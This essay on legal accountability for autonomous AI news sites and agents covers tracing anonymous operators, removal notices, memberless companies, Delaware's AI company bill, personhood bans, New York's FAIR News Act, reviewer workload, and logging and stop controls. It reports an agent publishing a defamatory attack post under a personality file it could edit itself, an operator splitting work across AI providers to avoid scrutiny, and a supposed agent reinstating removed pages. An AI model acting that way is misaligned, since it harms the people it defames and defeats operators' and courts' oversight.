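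Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an agent. He based these estimates partly on an account that nobody can verify. The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which contained the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Letting software rewrite its own instructions and publish according to them would be good evidence of negligence.

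Shambaugh had clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went inactive. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. His most effective remedy was probably the reply he began writing on the day of the attack, but many people would lack the time or expertise to write one.

He does not appear to have sued. He could have asked an American court to make GitHub disclose its account records. A defamation claim would have had to focus on the invented facts, since calling someone prejudiced is usually protected opinion. The operator had switched between AI models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing, but one company's billing records might still have identified who was paying. A model running on the operator's own computer would leave no such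 records.

### Finding a name

The pharmacist should first save a copy of the article and look for the site's legal notice, both of which are free. EU and UK law require commercial websites to identify their provider and give contact details. But an operator who wants to hide can leave the notice out or invent one, and a regulator trying to punish them would also have to find them first.

The next step is to look up the domain name. The public record names the registrar, the company that sold the domain, but most registrars have hidden individuals' names since the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, has offered a free service for requesting hidden details since 2023, but the registrar decides whether to disclose them. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires registrars to answer requests within 72 hours, but they may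 refuse. A similar lookup often identifies the hosting company, unless a service such as Cloudflare hides it.

If the site carries automated advertising, it probably has a public file called ads.txt that lists its advertising accounts. Some advertising networks also publish the names of the businesses they pay. Even if the name is confidential, the network has to send the money somewhere, so its records may be more reliable than those of a domain registrar that accepted a made-up name.

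A court can order these companies to disclose what they know. In the United States, the pharmacist would sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask for permission to subpoena the registrar, host or platform. The reply may contain only an email address and the internet address the operator logged in from. A second subpoena, to the internet provider, may produce a subscriber's name. Court fees are usually a few hundred dollars, but lawyers can cost thousands. Providers may also delete the records before the subpoena arrives.

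The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so American judges want evidence before they identify a speaker. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, in which a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. But the court excused public figures from proving actual malice at that stage, because they can hardly prove what an unknown person was thinking. The mayor could therefore learn the engineer's name and later lose the case because the engineer had never read the story. An operator who opposed the subpoena would have to defend the article as their own speech while denying any part in it.

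The English equivalent is a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1973 case. It requires someone who has become mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose that person's identity. The pharmacist must show a good arguable case that somebody wronged them and that they need the information to act. They would normally pay the other company's costs as well as their own, and could try to recover them from the wrongdoer later. Even an unopposed application can cost thousands of pounds. The pharmacist also has to move quickly, because England's normal time limit for defamation claims is one year.

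English courts can allow these applications to be served on companies abroad, but a foreign registrar may ignore the order. If the registrar is American, a federal statute lets people involved in foreign litigation ask a US court for the evidence instead. Even then, the search may turn up only a false name, a prepaid card or a privacy service that kept no logs. Someone who forgot about an agent is more likely to have paid with their own card.

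Knowing the operator's name may not be enough if the operator is abroad. Without a treaty, Hong Kong's courts normally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or accepted its court's jurisdiction. BNN could therefore ignore an Irish judgment at little risk if it had no property in Ireland. This is a good reason for Fanning to sue Microsoft as well.

### Getting the article removed

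An English claimant can win a defamation judgment without learning the operator's name. In 2015 the High Court awarded the law firm Brett Wilson £10,000 against the unknown people responsible for a website that had defamed it. Such an award is difficult to collect, but once a claimant has won, section 13 of the Defamation Act 2013 lets the court order a website's operator to remove the statement. The court can also order someone who was not the author, editor or publisher to stop distributing it, and this may cover the hosting company.

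Section 13 is of little use in an emergency because a court must first give judgment. It is also weak against an American host, since a 2010 federal law prevents US courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. Even if the host removes the page, an unattended agent told to keep the site running might treat the missing page as a fault and restore it, or move everything to a new host.

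Winning in an American court does not guarantee removal either. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment over reviews on Yelp, and a lower court ordered Yelp to take them down. California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from the order. GitHub could have made the same argument about the post on Shambaugh. A judgment can still help, because some companies voluntarily remove material when they see one.

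A notice under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act is much cheaper, and the pharmacist needs no lawyer to send one. Hosting companies that serve the EU must accept these notices electronically. The notice should give the article's address, explain why it is illegal, include the sender's name and email address, and confirm that the complaint is made in good faith. The host must then make a decision and tell the pharmacist. A host that ignores a notice can lose its protection from liability, but only if a careful company could see that the article was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A web host cannot know whether a pharmacist stole medicines, so a letter from the police or the pharmacy regulator would make the notice much stronger.

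People in the EU can also ask search engines to remove a page from results for their name. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine must comply if the person provides sufficient evidence that the page is manifestly inaccurate. The request is free and needs no court judgment. But the page stays online, other searches can still find it, and the change normally applies only within the EU. American law provides no similar right, though Google accepts removal requests under its own policies.

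Complaining to the site's advertising network is free as well. The network may stop paying a content farm that breaks its rules, and the operator may then delete the article to get the payments restored. The network has no general duty to act on a complaint, and losing advertising will not trouble an operator with a political sponsor.

The pharmacist should send all of these free complaints before paying for a court order. They may limit the damage within days, while identifying the operator could take months. If removal is the only aim, a successful notice to the host could make the search unnecessary.

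### A company with no members

The search could lead to a company with no owners. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law could allow this. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a business whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. Under Bayern's proposal, the founder starts as the only member and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions. The founder then withdraws, and the company continues to operate under the agreement.

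In this arrangement, the software controls a company that is already a legal person, and can use the company's powers to own property and make contracts without becoming a legal person itself. Many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that in some states an operating agreement can override this rule. If an agreement can't override it, two companies could each become the other's only member.

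Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes this way. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible but considered them dangerous, because criminals could use them and no single state could stop them, since a founder could register elsewhere. Scherer's objection seems stronger for now. The legislatures that wrote these laws were trying to make business easier for people, and no court appears to have upheld a memberless company run by software.

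If the arrangement did work, the company could own an autonomous outlet. It could buy a domain, rent a server and pay for a language model. Opening a bank account would be harder, because American banks normally have to identify an individual who controls the company. The company could use cryptocurrency for some payments.

A judgment against the company could recover no more than its assets, which might be a few hundred dollars and a domain name. Seizing the domain would at least take the site offline. A judge could fine the company for disobeying an order, but there would be nobody in it to jail. The pharmacist's best target would still be the engineer who founded the company. An LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongdoing, so the engineer could still be liable for carelessly building and releasing the agent. Withdrawing from the company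 would not remove that liability, but it could make the engineer harder to find before the time limit for suing expired.

### Delaware's version has an owner

Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would put an AI agent in charge of a company's daily business under state supervision. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Delaware's secretary of state, who would run the scheme, set out the plan with John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, which is leading its development. Nay had co-written a 2023 paper arguing that existing laws in several states did not clearly stop an AI from running a company.

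The June draft of the bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), rejects Bayern's central idea. Each AIC would need exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware business, and would dissolve without one. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, so AICs could not own each other. The company's founding certificate would name the member. The company would also need a registered agent, a business with a staffed office in Delaware that accepts legal papers. The pharmacist would therefore find it much easier to sue an AIC than to sue Acutus.

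An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, so it could publish news. During the trial, however, it could test its service only with "counterparties", which the draft limits to companies and other organisations. A public news site would fit these rules poorly, though an AIC might sell articles to other publishers.

The draft could also help with proving fault. It presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent possesses or could derive from its training. If the agent's database contained the court record clearing the mayor, the mayor could argue that the company knew its accusation was false. But a court might decide that a presumption in state law cannot satisfy the constitutional test of actual malice. The presumption is also extremely broad, because language models are trained on much of the public internet.

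Collecting the money is less certain. According to Spotlight Delaware, the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said it is meant to protect owners from liability for the AI's actions. The proposers' account in Fortune (2026) says the member loses this protection by underfunding the company or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. Under the draft, members also lose it if they knowingly or carelessly let the company go beyond its stated purpose.

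An AIC would have to keep a minimum amount of cash, set by the secretary of state, and its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by at least that amount. If the company fell short, the member would have to add money, and a creditor could enforce this duty. Read literally, this rule would make the member cover the shortfall caused by a large libel judgment. But the draft also makes the company's debts solely its own, so a court would have to reconcile the two rules.

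If the member's protection held, splitting a business into many companies would reduce what plaintiffs could collect. Suppose the minimum was $25,000 and the operator of 17 local sites put each site in its own AIC. A pharmacist who won $500,000 against one of them could count on collecting only 5% of it. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank identifies this as a basic weakness of limited liability for AI in a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Such entities cost almost nothing to create, so a minimum for each one provides little security. Zucca also points out that a fault in one widely used model could cause harm through many companies at once. Delaware's committee could refuse an operator's 17 applications during the trial, but a permanent scheme with automatic registration would lack that check.

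The plan is still far from becoming law. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, requested documents about it on October 26. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the bill. The draft would exempt many of the records companies submit to regulators from public information requests. The pharmacist could still seek evidence from the AIC in a lawsuit, but a journalist investigating its other mistakes would find evidence harder to get.

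### Should the agent itself be a legal person?

The best argument for making an AI system a legal person is that claimants would always have somebody to sue. A law could require each agent to register and carry insurance, and the pharmacist could claim on the policy without finding the engineer or proving what the engineer knew. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering whether to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" and require them to make good the damage they caused. By 2020 it had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

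This proposal is attractive because of the insurance, but insurance does not require the agent to have legal personality. A law could just as easily require the operator to buy the policy, as most countries do for cars. If the agent were the defendant, the operator could also decide how much a victim can recover by choosing how much money to give the agent. An operator willing to run an anonymous website would probably not register an agent either.

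Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose legal personality for AI and warn that machine-only corporations could cause humans to lose power. They want people to keep control of AI systems so that the systems cannot shield anyone from liability. State lawmakers also worry about companies evading responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed SB 837 in April 2026, by 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. The bill excludes AI from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki lists it among the measures the governor signed that month, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without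 an Exit* (2026) still described it as pending in June. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March, and proposals in Ohio and Missouri would also rule out legal personhood for AI.

The Regulatory Review article criticises these laws as premature and too categorical because scientists are still studying whether AI could be conscious. That objection is barely relevant to who should pay for a libel. Companies have legal personality without being conscious, and a legislature could deny software that status now and reconsider later.

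These laws would stop the engineer from naming the agent as the defendant in their place. They would not clearly stop an AI from managing a company, because the company would be the legal person. American states generally recognise companies formed in other states, so a Delaware AIC could probably publish news about people in Idaho despite Idaho's law.

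## Which proposals would make a human answerable, and would they work?

If software is denied legal personality, the engineer can't name the agent as the defendant, but that doesn't give the pharmacist anyone else to pursue. Other proposals would require a person to read each article before it is published, or make a person or an insurer pay for a false one. Less demanding proposals rely on labels, codes or records. The bill that came closest to requiring human review lost that requirement before it passed.

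### New York's FAIR News Act

The original version of New York's Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act (FAIR News Act), on the New York State Senate website, required a human to review, before publication, any news content that generative AI had created "in whole or in material part". The reviewer had to be a worker with authority to approve, reject or change the content, and reviewed content still needed a label when published. The sponsors, State Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic, promised in a New York State Senate announcement that the reviewer would be an employee with editorial control.

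The bill did not define what counts as a review. Someone at The Wire by Acutus apparently clicked through the AI reviewer's objections in under a minute, and the site could have claimed that this was enough. It is also unclear how the rule would have worked at an outlet with no staff, where the engineer would have to be both employer and worker. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08451* lists another New York bill, S9542, which would ban newspapers and magazines, in print or online, that are produced by AI without "significant human oversight". That standard sounds more demanding but is just as open to argument.

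Lawmakers dropped the review duty, the job protections and the safeguards for sources before passing the FAIR News Act in June 2026. The Senate passed it 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The state's broadcasters still opposed the bill, although the New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* acknowledged that the "onerous provisions" were gone.

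The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), requires only a label on news content that generative AI substantially created. It applies to any such content accessible in New York, so it would reach almost any website that publishes it. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, and the court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The text does not specify whether 300 unlabelled articles published in one day would be one offence or 300. If they were 300, the penalties could total $1,496,000.

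Content that is eligible for copyright registration needs no label. American copyright law protects only what a human author created, so an article that an agent wrote alone would need a label. So would an AI draft that an editor approved unchanged after checking every fact, because the editor would have added nothing that copyright protects. But someone who rewrote several paragraphs without checking anything might avoid the label. The EU's AI Act is more sensible here, because its exception depends on whether anyone examined the substance.

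Unions representing journalists, writers and actors support the bill. Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) quotes Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, who pointed out that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines at will and nobody can enforce them. It also quotes two critics. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that the bill would force news organisations to carry the state's preferred message, and that injunctions could become a tool of political censorship. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asked whether using AI for research or to polish grammar would make an article "substantially" AI-created.

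The vagueness is a bigger problem for ordinary newspapers than for autonomous outlets, whose articles AI plainly created. Rottman's objection applies to both, because the operator of an automated site is also a speaker, and the state would be telling that speaker what to publish.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto the bill, and does not appear to have decided by early December. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their output might be inaccurate. That bill had also passed almost unanimously, and Hochul objected partly because it could violate free-speech protections by covering artistic work (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act is narrower, but news has at least as much constitutional protection as fiction. Hochul could also sign it in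 exchange for changes, as she did with at least five of the 61 bills she had just dealt with (Clark 2026, *Full list*).

If New York brought back the review duty, the duty would face a harder constitutional test than the label does, because the state would be telling publishers how to edit. Its defenders could reply that an outlet with no editor has no editorial judgement to protect. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a company that hands its content choices to AI is still expressing anything, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

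### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a review duty applied to the outlet that publishes 300 items a day. At 12 minutes an item, reviewing a day's output would take 60 hours, which is eight reviewers each working a shift of seven and a half hours. Because the outlet publishes seven days a week, it would need at least 12 reviewers working five days each, without allowing for holidays or illness. At an illustrative $40 an hour, the reviewing would cost $876,000 a year, or $8 an item.

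In twelve minutes, a person can open the source and compare names, charges and figures, but can't phone the pharmacist and wait for a reply.

A review duty would burden many existing AI-native newsrooms much less. Ryan Merket could review RuntimeWire's 21 stories a day in a little over four hours, and the 20 to 30 drafts that pass Moj Kraj's filter would take four to six hours. Most of the burden would fall on sites that publish in bulk, including many AI content farms. The think tank R Street Institute's op-ed *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) warned that New York's labelling mandate would fall hardest on the smallest outlets. The burden of a review duty, however, depends mainly on how many items an outlet publishes per employee, so a village newspaper with one editor and ten stories a day would manage.

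### How many errors would reviewers catch?

Each of the eight reviewers would read 37 or 38 items a shift. If one item in 1,000 contains a seriously false claim about someone, a reviewer would see one about every 27 shifts, or every five weeks. The rest of the time, careful reading would seem to achieve very little.

People are bad at staying alert in these conditions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but when the code looked right and passed the checks, they often missed the defect and still felt confident that they had looked properly. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed it.

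Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI and found that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. Both groups were small, and neither was checking news. But if a run of good results makes people less careful, a reviewer who has read sound articles for five weeks is unlikely to be fully alert when the pharmacist story arrives.

A better review screen may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people verify an agent's work from a record of its steps. People missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface then spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. At an outlet under pressure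 to publish, such an interface could even be harmful, because reviewers might approve stories faster and more confidently while making just as many mistakes.

Journalists miss AI errors as well. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professionals used AI to turn articles into short video scripts. An editor later found six major and eight minor errors. AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. One journalist kept the phrase "training railings" in a script because "I thought it was a thing." The study was very small, and many of the errors were empty dialogue or missing facts rather than false accusations.

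An editor's seniority doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, worked from AI summaries of reports without checking the quotations. According to *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), 15 of his 53 Substack posts contained fabricated quotations. A freelance journalist found them, and Vandermeersch's employer suspended him. A named human therefore did answer for the mistakes, but only after an outsider had checked the quotations.

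None of these experiments had journalists check hundreds of articles a day for libel, so nobody knows how many false accusations the eight reviewers would catch.

Reviewing only the doubtful items would take less time, if the software can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by just 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target. For an outlet with 300 items a day, a gap that size would mean nearly six extra hours of reading. A news outlet would need to be right far more than 76% of the time, but the comparison shows that a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs.

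### A named human for every outlet

A legislature could impose a much lighter burden by requiring every automated news site to name a person who answers for it, as France and Germany already do for online news in general. The burden would be the same whether a site published three articles a day or 300. No legislature appears to be considering such a rule specifically for autonomous outlets. It would make the most difference in the UK and the US, and in countries such as Sweden and Italy where a website can often avoid having a responsible editor.

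Requiring an autonomous outlet to name a responsible person would probably be unconstitutional in the US. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills to name the people who wrote, printed or distributed them. The outlet's operator would lose anonymity under such a requirement, even if a state argued that software doesn't need it.

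Enforcement is difficult everywhere because an operator who wants to hide can print an invented name. A law could instead require the companies an operator deals with to check who is responsible. If advertising networks had to confirm the named person's identity before paying a site, they would expose many content farms. But a site funded by a political sponsor could do without advertising, so domain registrars and hosts would have to check too. That would also make anonymous publishing harder for people with good reasons to fear exposure.

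### The moral crumple zone

A named editor may be a real person but still the wrong one to hold responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed it and profit from it.

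One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room with misleading instruments.

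Elish also discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

Kasturi Chakraborty, whose byline BNN's software put on the Dave Fanning story, was in a similar position when readers wrote to her. Mandatory review could put many more people in that position. An operator could hire a freelancer to approve 300 articles a day and then, when the pharmacist's lawyer called, name the freelancer as the person who approved the story. Unlike the old straw editor, who agreed to take the blame for a wage, the freelancer might not have accepted that role. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that, for AI in general, a "human-in-the-loop" shifts liability to users and contractors. It adds that people are generally ineffective as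 backups to automation because they lose track of a system they are not actively controlling.

One reply is that a reviewer's approval does not transfer the organisation's legal responsibility to the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent, including decisions to freeze accounts. Under EU data protection law, the organisation still answers for the frozen accounts. The approvals are evidence that the oversight failed, and the remedy is to fix the step where the error entered the system. For BNN, that would have meant stopping the software from choosing a photograph for an unnamed defendant, rather than relying on an editor to notice the error.

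This reply works for English libel law, where the pharmacist can sue the business that published the story. It works less well in Italy, where Article 57 of the Penal Code can make the responsible director personally liable for failing to supervise. A director with too much to read and no power over the software would be in the position Elish describes.

The objection is weak in the engineer's case, because the blame falls on the person with the most control. A law that required a named human could therefore avoid most crumple zones by requiring that person to control the agent. French law comes close by giving the post to the owner, and Swedish law voids any restriction on the responsible publisher's power to keep an item from being published. An owner who appoints somebody else should remain liable too, because otherwise the appointment mainly serves to protect the owner.

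### Liability without fault

A country could also make operators pay for false stories even if they were careful. English and Irish libel law already does this, subject to defences, so the change would matter most where claimants must prove fault.

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In the US, the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability and compulsory insurance, mainly to deter AI developers from risking catastrophes. None of these proposals was designed for news.

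The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation, and its preamble excludes the content of digital files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that bad advice in a printed newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The Austrian paper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction.

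The economic argument for strict liability is that operators can work out for themselves which precautions are worth paying for. In the earlier example, the outlet publishes 300 items a day and makes 110 seriously false claims a year, all of them in its 15 daily accusations. If one victim in 20 gets compensation, at an average cost to the operator of $50,000, the total is $275,000 a year. If reviewers catch half of the false claims, the operator saves $137,500 a year.

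| What the operator does | Cost of review a year | Compensation avoided a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 300 items | $876,000 | $137,500 |
| Reads only the 15 accusations | $43,800 | $137,500 |

An operator who had to pay without proof of fault would therefore read the accusations and leave the rest to software, or would stop publishing accusations. This seems better than a law that requires a person to read everything, even weather forecasts. But in the example, 19 out of 20 victims get nothing, so the operator pays for only a fraction of the harm and will take too little care.

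Strict liability is also useless against an operator who has no money, so its supporters usually propose requiring insurance or a bond as well. An insurer would want to know whether the agent covers crime, what its verifiers can block and how often the site has had to publish corrections, and it could charge a careless operator more. But cover may be hard to get, because American insurers have had standard wording since early 2026 for excluding generative AI claims from general business policies. If nobody will sell the cover at a reasonable price, requiring it would amount to a ban on autonomous outlets.

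The main objection concerns free speech. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court ruled out liability without fault for defamation in matters of public concern, so an American version would require changing constitutional law. Requiring a bond has a worse history. A British law of 1819 targeted radical papers by making publishers of cheap political papers guarantee £300 in London, or £200 elsewhere, against future libel fines. France's press law of 1881 abolished a similar deposit, and its Article 5 still allows anyone to publish a newspaper without one.

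Supporters could answer that a bond required only for unattended software would exempt human journalists. But a public relations firm could still afford it much more easily than someone covering a small town with an agent and a few hundred dollars. An insurance requirement that applied only to accusations against named people would be easier to defend, since an outlet could avoid it by leaving such stories to others.

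### Labels and bot identification

Few outlets label AI-written news voluntarily. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an audit of 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The AI detector Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers examined 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims, which gave readers some reason to want disclosure.

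Experiments suggest why publishers keep quiet about using AI. In a 2024 study with nearly 5,000 American and British participants, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false, and even when a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. In another experiment, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that Americans trusted news less when it carried an AI label, although they did not rate the articles themselves as less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources largely offset the loss of trust.

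A plain label therefore reduces trust in a careful outlet about as much as in a careless one. It warns readers about everything the outlet publishes, which may be fair, but it does not help them tell a good article from a bad one or find anyone responsible. Operators who leave it off also gain an advantage. Toff and Simon's result suggests that showing readers where the information came from would be more useful.

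A longer label can also tell readers where to complain. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) gives examples of wording from an eye-tracking study. A one-line version discloses that an AI tool largely generated the article. A detailed version adds that human editors reviewed it before publication and gives an email address for reporting errors. An autonomous outlet could not truthfully include the sentence about human editors, but it could name its operator and give an email address that a person checks. The AI Act's two-letter label does not require an operator's name or a contact address.

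Britain's Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill would require bots that visit British websites to declare who operates them, how to contact the operator and what they want the content for. It would not require a label on AI-written articles. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, reported that the bosses of eight national newspapers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill in October 2026. They want to see who is taking their journalism so that they can charge for it or refuse access.

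The bill could still help identify the people behind autonomous outlets, many of which collect news by sending software to other sites. If the engineer's agent copied a local newspaper's article, the newspaper's server would record the engineer's name. The pharmacist would not see that record, but could ask the newspaper for it. If the agent searched the web through an AI company's service, however, the record might name that company instead. Operators could also lie about who they are. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, introduced the bill as a private member's bill, and few of these become law without the government's help. The bill's second reading was due on 16 October.

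### Professional codes and press councils

The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders launched with partner organisations in November 2023, states that human decisions should remain central to an outlet's long-term strategy and daily editorial choices, and that the outlet is always accountable for what it publishes. Redazione Zero meets the principle on accountability but not the one on human decisions, since Emilio Salmeri accepts the consequences of choices that software makes. The charter is voluntary, and no court or regulator enforces it.

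The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, issued guidelines on AI in journalism the same month. They cover the whole process from the decision to use AI to its effects on readers, and include a checklist for newsrooms that buy AI tools from outside suppliers. This is good advice for an editor, but an outlet without one has nobody to work through the checklist. A conscientious operator could still do it once when setting up the agent.

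Press councils can do more because they hear complaints. Germany's Press Council holds publishers that accept its code responsible for all their editorial content, including AI-generated content. It has reprimanded a recipe magazine for not disclosing that its pictures of food were AI-generated. In its guidance on AI, the British regulator Impress calls for human editorial oversight. No press council appears to have ruled on an outlet with no human editor, or on whether such an outlet may join.

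An autonomous outlet could probably join some press councils, since membership normally depends on the publisher, not on who writes the articles. The publisher has to accept a code, answer complaints and print the council's decisions. Salmeri could do this. The engineer could promise to, but would break that promise by leaving the inbox to the agent. A council that requires human oversight before publication would have to reject both or change its rules.

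Britain's Crime and Courts Act 2013 protects members of an approved press regulator from some additional damages in court. These provisions apply to publishers whose news comes from "different authors" and is subject to editorial control. A site written entirely by one agent might not meet that definition, because it may have no authors in the legal sense.

Letting automated outlets join the council seems better than keeping them out. The pharmacist would get a free complaints procedure, and the council would learn how such outlets go wrong. But a membership badge could make a content farm look respectable, so the council would need to check that a real person answers its letters and expel members that stop replying. Membership would not affect operators who never apply.

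Union contract negotiations have produced the strongest limits on AI in newsrooms over the past two years, according to Ethics and Journalism, but an autonomous outlet has no staff to negotiate a contract. Frazier suggests giving readers and other interested groups a say through media cooperatives. If local residents owned the engineer's site, they could vote to ban crime reporting or dismiss the engineer, but only if they were interested enough to attend the meetings.

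### Logs, deadlines and a stop control

A signed log would show how a story came about. For each article, the software would record the source, the instructions in force, the model's version, the verifiers' warnings and the time of publication. Each entry would also contain a short code calculated from the previous one, so if anyone altered an old entry, it would no longer match the code in the next. A digital signature would show which outlet's key had been used to sign the entry. The outlet would need to deposit copies of the codes with an outsider, since an operator who held everything could rewrite the log and recalculate the codes.

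With such a log, the pharmacist could learn whether the accusation came from a source or from the model, and whether the engineer had overridden a warning. Those facts would be valuable evidence of negligence. An operator who expects to be sued has good reason not to keep a log, so the law would have to require it or let a court assume that a missing log would have counted against the operator.

But if a site bars humans from publishing directly, as The Machine Herald does, a perfect log would confirm that no person had approved any article. The log would identify a signing key, but the key's usefulness depends on how reliably it can be linked to a real person.

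Logs also cover only the outlet's own system. They can show which text a model received and produced, but not why it added an accusation. In a 2024 chapter for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a media scholar argued that a free press must be able to understand and correct its own mistakes, and that reliance on proprietary AI weakens this ability. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of about 200 publications, reached the related conclusion that editorial authority can move from newsrooms to the suppliers of their AI systems. When a supplier updates its model, the outlet's news judgement may change without any decision by the operator, though a log would at least record the date of the update.

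A correction deadline would be simple to add. Redazione Zero already promises readers a response within 48 hours. But software can meet any deadline by immediately rejecting the complaint, so the rule has to require a person to decide. It also needs a penalty for missing the deadline, such as having to take the article down until someone has looked at it. That penalty should apply only to complaints that include evidence, since otherwise anyone could suppress a true story for a few days by objecting to it.

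A stop control lets a person halt publication immediately. Most operators already have one, because they can cut off the agent's access to the site. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, could have stopped it at any time but left it running for six days after the post appeared.

The control would do more if the publishing system required a named person to sign in every few days and stopped the agent when nobody did. This would shut down outlets whose operators had died, lost interest or forgotten about them, which no fine or label can do. Signing in would not prove that the person had read anything, and they could set up a second agent to sign in for them. But they would have to do that deliberately, and a court could examine that decision.

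### Testing the proposals against an editor's three jobs

The table shows which of an editor's jobs each proposal would give to a human, assuming that the operator complies.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Deciding what to publish | Answering in law | Correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of every item | Dropped from New York's bill | Yes, if the reviewer has time and authority | Not by itself, and the reviewer may take the blame | Only before publication |
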